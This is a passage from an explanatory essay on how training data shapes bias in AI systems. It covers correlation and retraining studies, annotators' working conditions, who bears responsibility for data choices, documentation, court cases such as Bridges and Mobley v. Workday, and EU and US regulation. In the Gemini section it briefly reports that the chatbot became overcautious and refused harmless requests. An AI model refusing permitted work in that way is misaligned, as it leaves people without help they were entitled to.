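Girrbach and colleagues also measured how closely gender bias in models follows gender bias in the data. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among the pictures whose captions used it, counting only pictures that showed just men or just women. Then they measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. They also used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures for each word and counted the women in them.

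They plotted every word as a point, with the bias in the data along one axis and the bias in the model along the other, and drew the straight line that fitted the points best. The measure of fit is called R²:

R² = 1 − (variation around the line) / (total variation in the model's bias)

R² measures how well a straight line predicts a model's gender bias for each word from the bias in its training data. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line is no better than giving every word the same average value. For CLIP, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the pictures used to test it. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.63 and 0.64. Girrbach and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the data predicts 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias. If "sailor" is a more male word than "client" in the captions, it usually is for the model too.

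The figure does not mean that the data caused 60 to 70% of the bias and the model's design the rest. The fit can be perfect even when the generator amplifies the bias. If the training pictures for three words show men 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the generator draws men 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, it has doubled every gap between the words. The points still lie on a straight line, so R² is 1.

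The remaining 30 to 40% could also come from the data. A word may pick up a gender indirectly, by appearing often with another word that has one. Some of the variation must also be measurement error. Curves improved the fit by only one to three percentage points, so a more complicated relationship of the same kind would not explain much of the remainder.

A correlation also can't show how changing the data would affect the model. Words that appear mostly with men differ from other words in many ways, including the places and objects shown with them, and any of these differences could affect the model. The evidence is even less direct for Stable Diffusion because it was trained on parts of LAION-5B instead of LAION-400M, although the researchers expected the two datasets to be similar. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

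### Retraining language models on altered text

A better test of cause is to edit the data and train again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this for part of a language model's training. They took a saved copy of a half-trained model and swapped the gender of the pronouns in the documents it would read next that mentioned certain professions. They then trained the model on the edited documents and compared it with the original on sentences that require working out whom a pronoun refers to. Models usually do better on these sentences when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job.

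The experiment supports a causal link between the data and the bias, but how often a pronoun appears with a profession did not fully explain the bias. This is partly to be expected, because the model had been trained on a lot of unedited text before the experiment began.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared whole training runs in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They used two standard tests made of sentence pairs, such as one sentence that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. One model acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of its initial training, while it was also learning basic language skills. The bias tended to be stronger where the stereotypical words appeared together in the training text more often than by chance.

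They then tested 25 models that another team had trained with the same settings on different mixtures of text. Removing Reddit posts from one mixture brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the score on one test by 3.7 points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

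Models trained on only one of two collections scored 61.0% and 61.9%, but a model trained on a mixture with three-quarters from the second scored 63.5%. The mixture's higher score may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting values and the order of the data. Their scores on the same test had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. If larger models vary as much, two runs on identical data would differ by at least 1.6 points, the mixture's lead over the better single collection, nearly a fifth of the time. On the other test, the ten models' scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points.

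Curators therefore can't yet tell which documents to add or remove to make a model less biased. *Position: Don't Just “Fix it in Post”* (2026) describes current attempts as trial and error. Yahia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers need to intervene during initial training, because later stages, including training on preferences, changed the overall scores very little. But their tests measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and a chatbot may have learned not to write a stereotype that it still rates as likely.

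## Who is responsible for the choice of data

Experiments can trace a bias to a label or a collection of web pages, but they can't settle who ought to have chosen differently. Usually several people could have done so. One person wrote the labelling instructions, another accepted the dataset, a manager approved the product, and a different organisation bought it and used it on the public. The table shows what people in each position tend to know, what they can change and what they gain.

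| Position | What they tend to know | What they can change | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | The item on the screen, but often not its purpose | One label at a time, within fixed categories | A low wage or a few cents per task |
| Instruction writer | The categories and the planned product | What counts as a right answer | Labels that suit the product |
| Engineer | The sources and the test results | Sources, filters, weights and tests | Recognition for the model, little for the data |
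| Manager | What the staff report | Budget, deadline and launch | A product to sell |
| Supplier | The training data and its own tests | The product, for every customer at once | Fees |
| Deployer | Whom the system flags or rejects | Whether and how to use it | Faster, cheaper decisions |
| Regulator | What the others disclose | Rules and penalties | No direct profit, but less work if nobody complains |

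### Annotators and their clients

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) examines who decides what a picture shows. The researchers spent several weeks at two labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews there and at other firms. They found that the client nearly always made this decision.

One client of the Sofia company emailed instructions for labelling photos that would train a face recognition model. The annotators had to draw a box around each face and pick a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". Nearly all the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no obvious category for them. None of them questioned the list. The annotator who ran the project called the work easy because the email contained everything he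 needed. The company's founder said that when in doubt, "we usually obey everything that they say".

Clients seldom had to overrule annotators. Most annotators found the labels self-evident, and those who disagreed tended to give way. On one project, a reviewer in Buenos Aires was sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then she concluded that she had been wrong. When another client let the Argentine team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the team tried to guess which ones the client would like.

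*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes more open conflict between workers and clients. It draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, many with Venezuelans who label data through online platforms. A worker called Gonzalo said that clients would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and would mark him wrong if he judged it from his perspective as a Latino. In one set of instructions, workers were told that their "individual opinion" was valued, but that anyone giving low-quality answers "will be banned and not paid". In practice, low quality meant disagreeing with the client. An engineer at a German company similarly defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines".

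A ban was a serious threat. The platform workers earned about $20 a week on average, at a time when they put Venezuela's minimum wage at about $1 a month. The platforms also paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, so anyone banned before then lost the money.

The people who write instructions also have blind spots. One client's labels for street scenes covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but didn't cover people lying down, as homeless people often do, until a later update. Platform workers had no way to report such gaps to clients.

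These studies can't show how common such conflicts are. They share some interviews. The researchers chose companies that hire poor people and refugees partly because they expected tensions over power there, and they found the platform workers through online support groups. But the arrangement is widespread. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) presents case studies from Europe, Africa and Latin America in which data work takes place outside the organisation building the AI. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) cites the Venezuelan fieldwork to support the point that weak local institutions leave foreign platforms free to set the rules.

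### Engineers and managers

Engineers can change far more than annotators can, but their careers give them little reason to. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who were building AI for high-stakes uses such as health care, farming and lending. One of them said, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work." A better model can lead to publications, citations and job offers, while improvements to a dataset are hard to measure and easy to overlook. University courses used clean practice data, so many engineers had never learned to collect their own, although 74% of those interviewed had to do so from scratch. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for good data.

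Of the 53 engineers, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a neglected data problem causes others later. Some cascades went unnoticed for two or three years, by which time the engineer who chose the data may well have changed jobs. These figures are self-reported and cover every sort of data problem, including dirty camera lenses, so they do not measure discrimination. The incentives would be the same for biased data, though, because spending a month finding harmless photos of dark-skinned people does little for an engineer's career.

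Managers decide whether anyone gets that month, and they may also benefit from not knowing about a problem. An intern assessing the Sofia company's social impact told Miceli and colleagues that clients would probably "prefer an outsourcing company that doesn't ask too many questions". Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who could have asked, and Clarifai can't claim it at all, because the company kept its filter after Raji had explained what was wrong with it.

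### The problem of many hands

Everyone involved in choosing training data can point to somebody else as responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

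Responsibility is hard to assign partly because information is missing. Miceli and colleagues found that the companies recorded neither who had made a decision about the labels nor why. But the problem would remain even with perfect records. Suppose a label requires three votes, and five annotators all vote to label a photo "kleptomaniac". The photo would still have got the label if any one of them had voted no, so each can truthfully say that their own vote made no difference, even though the five votes together produced the label.

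One reply is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything. This gives bosses a strong reason to find out what their staff are doing, but it blames a boss whom the staff deceived, and it excuses the staff. Another is to blame the organisation as a whole, which is often fair but lets every individual avoid blame. Thompson rejected both as general solutions. He preferred to judge people individually, by what they contributed, whether they could have known better and whether they were free to act otherwise. On this view, other people's guilt does not reduce one's own. The manager at St George's who told a colleague to keep quiet about the admissions program is responsible for that, however many others also knew.

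Thompson's test also applies to people who never work with the data. Someone who sets up a project so that annotators can't report a missing category has contributed to whatever goes wrong as a result.

Nissenbaum suggested separating blame from compensation. The law can make a producer pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless, as it often does with defective goods, because the producer is best placed to prevent the harm. A rejected job applicant would then not have to find out whether an annotator, an engineer or a manager had made the mistake. But a rich company may come to treat the payments as a running cost, so there is still reason to ask who was to blame, and Thompson's test is a reasonable way to do it.

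### How far annotators share the blame

An annotator may be the only person who looks at an item, in which case nobody else can catch a careless or malicious answer. Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels, as the studies of hate speech found. Annotators have some freedom to act, too. Workers at the Buenos Aires company organised and won fixed salaries, and Venezuelan workers wrote guides for one another and warned of faulty tasks. On this argument, workers who can organise for better pay could also object to a racist label.

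A worker recalled that trainers in one platform's unpaid training course said that if a self-driving car hit a police car because someone had labelled police cars as ordinary ones, the mistake would be the labeller's. This can't be right, since a company whose car crashes because of one person's labels has failed to check its data and test its car.

Thompson's two excuses, ignorance and compulsion, both apply to many annotators. In Sofia, most did not know what their labels were for. Their software usually gave them a fixed list of categories that they could not add to. A worker with diabetes told Miceli and Posada that she could not risk losing the job, because it was her only income and paid for her insulin. Refusing a task would have achieved little, since the platform could give it to someone else.

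Annotators are therefore responsible for labels they give carelessly or out of spite, but hardly at all for the categories. Miceli and colleagues warn that research on annotators' personal biases can put all the responsibility on the workers. Munir and colleagues similarly want developers to treat many failures attributed to annotators as flaws in how institutions set up the work.

### Datasheets and model cards

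Documentation is the usual remedy for not knowing who decided what. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first posted in 2018, borrows an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what they removed, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and who maintains it.

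A model card does the same for a finished model. It lists the intended uses and gives test results separately for different groups. Raji drew on her experience at Clarifai when she worked on the format at Google with a team led by Margaret Mitchell. Google introduced it in 2019, according to MIT Technology Review, and companies including OpenAI and Hugging Face later adopted similar practices.

A datasheet's usefulness depends on its details. Clarifai's problem would have shown up only in separate figures for the pornography and the stock photos. Miceli and colleagues would add questions about power, such as who chose the categories and who settled disagreements. They want clients to answer too, because an annotation company often doesn't know.

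Documentation also protects whoever keeps it. The Buenos Aires company recorded every change a client made to the instructions so it could prove it had done what the client asked. It also sent monthly reports, which some clients insisted on receiving but never read.

Many developers still publish little about their data. Paullada and colleagues cite a review of face datasets that found many were vague about how annotators had assigned race and gender. The chatbot documents that Chalkidis reviewed mostly left out how developers chose prompts and filtered people's ratings. Companies may regard such details as trade secrets. The client for a Bulgarian project on damaged cars wouldn't let Miceli and colleagues publish its labels.

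None of this work measures whether documented datasets lead to fairer models. A datasheet can make a bad choice visible, but someone with the power to act still has to read it. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) predicts that curators' work will become more visible as people recognise how much discrimination starts with data. So far, the law has done more than professional pride to make that work visible.

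### A police force and its supplier

In August 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales rejected a common excuse from deployers, that they can't check a product because the supplier keeps its data secret. The case was *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The force had been scanning crowds with face recognition software from the Japanese company NEC. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said its cameras had scanned him twice.

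British public bodies have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality between groups. South Wales Police had never tried to find out, either directly or through an independent test, whether the software was biased by race or sex. A witness from NEC said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. But NEC treated the details as commercially confidential, and an expert witness for Bridges said he could not assess the software without them. The court thought the secrecy understandable but held that the police could not hand their duty over to a supplier.

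The force also pointed out that an officer checked every match before acting on it. The judges found this insufficient, partly because people misidentify faces too.

The police broke the law by failing to check whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. Bridges also won on officers' wide discretion over whom and where to scan, and on a faulty privacy assessment. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned a test of their live system, and in 2023 the National Physical Laboratory reported finding no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the police used. The ruling led to the sort of check that the force should have made at the start, but it did not stop police from searching custody photos for years with other software whose bias they had not dealt with. The equality duty applies only to public functions,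 so it doesn't bind a shop or a private employer.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

An ongoing US case may settle whether rejected job applicants can sue the supplier of screening software. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday, and all had turned him down, one of them at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

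American job discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could count as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact to continue. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

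The court has not finally decided whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and reject the plaintiffs' proposed wider classes, which could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday adds that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer turns on and configures the features itself. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on the group of 15,000.

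Workday's defence raises the problem of many hands in court. It could be a good defence on the facts, because a feature that an employer never switched on can't have rejected anyone. But if only employers were liable, Mobley would need to sue more than 100 of them, and each could reply that it had not built the software. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Training data under the EU's AI Act

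The AI Act puts the main duty for training data on the developer, which it calls the provider. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which under Annex III include many used for hiring, university admissions, welfare and policing. Under the amended Article 10, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also suit the people and places on which the deployer will use the system. Developers must identify gaps in the data and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when Rotterdam retrained its system each year on its own investigations.

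A small group can be disadvantaged even when the data is representative, so the duty to find and reduce bias may matter more than the better-known duty to use representative data.

None of this applies to the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027, or to AI built into regulated products such as machinery until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in the meantime might instead complain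 of too little regulation, although ordinary discrimination and data protection law still applies.

The postponement came in an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026. It also changed who may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to look for bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the exception that originally allowed this, Article 10(5) of the Act, which covered only developers of high-risk systems. The amendment replaces that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of other AI.

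An organisation may use the exception only if other data, including artificial or anonymous data, is inadequate for the purpose. It must limit access to the data, secure it, keep it from other parties and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the exception to remain available only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope. The final text uses the words "strictly necessary".

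Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but Article 4a does not require other developers to do so. A company that would rather not know whether its chatbot disadvantages an ethnic group can no longer claim that the law prevents it from checking, but it can still choose not to check.

The amendment also transfers the developer's duties to a business that turns somebody else's AI into a high-risk system. The original developer must then tell that business about known limitations and failures and give it access for testing, unless the developer had clearly specified that the system should not be used for high-risk purposes. Developers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with the suppliers of the tools and services they use. These suppliers might include a labelling company, but the developer still has to comply with Article 10.

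### American states and the federal government

Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 AI act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers had to give deployers a summary of the training data and describe how they had checked its sources for bias. Deployers had to assess the system's effects and offer people an appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under it. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, and in 2026 they took up a narrower replacement focused on telling people about automated decisions.

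Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports. New York City requires employers to have hiring tools audited for bias, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But in December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

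The federal government has moved the other way. President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact liability doesn't stop private lawsuits such as Mobley's. In July 2025 another order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its examples of ideological bias include the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The order applies only to government purchases, but developers who want federal contracts have a reason to follow it. A third order, in December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It argued that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently.

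### Whether a correction removes bias or adds it

The July order's main example involved Google's chatbot Gemini. In February 2024, people asked it for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some of the soldiers it drew were Black or Asian. It also drew popes, Vikings and American founding fathers with historically inaccurate races and sexes. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and it did not start restoring the feature until August.

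Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world might want that when they asked for pictures of football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning had failed to account for requests where showing a range was plainly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google did not publish the details of the tuning. It attributed the fault to an attempt to correct the model's outputs, not to who appeared in the original training pictures.

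Critics of such corrections argue that the data, whatever its faults, records something real. They say that altering it to match a preferred distribution makes the system less truthful and lets a few employees impose their politics on everyone who uses the product. When the system makes decisions about people, a correction can also mean treating individuals differently because of their group, which discrimination law is supposed to prevent.

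People who favour correction reply that the data is not neutral, because somebody chose the websites, search terms and labels, and that leaving the result alone is also a choice. Models can exaggerate the patterns they learn, so an uncorrected image generator may show a smaller share of women among doctors than exists in either its training pictures or the actual profession. Colorado's legislators accepted part of this argument. Under their act, it was not discrimination to use AI to widen a pool of applicants or redress past discrimination.

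The two sides are often talking about different corrections. Suppose women are 40% of a country's doctors but 20% of the doctors in the training pictures (invented numbers). Raising their share of the generated pictures to 40% makes the system more accurate, and a critic who cares about truth should welcome it. Raising it to 50% makes the pictures match a goal instead of the facts, and not everyone shares that goal. Pictures of German soldiers in 1943 needed no such correction. A general instruction to vary the people in every picture applies equally to all these cases, so it was bound to get some of them wrong.

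For decisions about people, the disagreement is often about whether the labels are right, as with Amsterdam's reweighting. Independently rechecking a random sample of old cases could help settle that, but people would still have to decide what to do when accurate labels record a difference between groups caused by an earlier injustice.

American law limits some corrections for bias. A 1991 federal law bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, sex or religion. New Haven later threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was itself racial discrimination. An employer could discard such results only with strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact. Reweighting old CVs before training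 a model does not directly change any applicant's score, and it is unsettled whether a court would treat it the same way.
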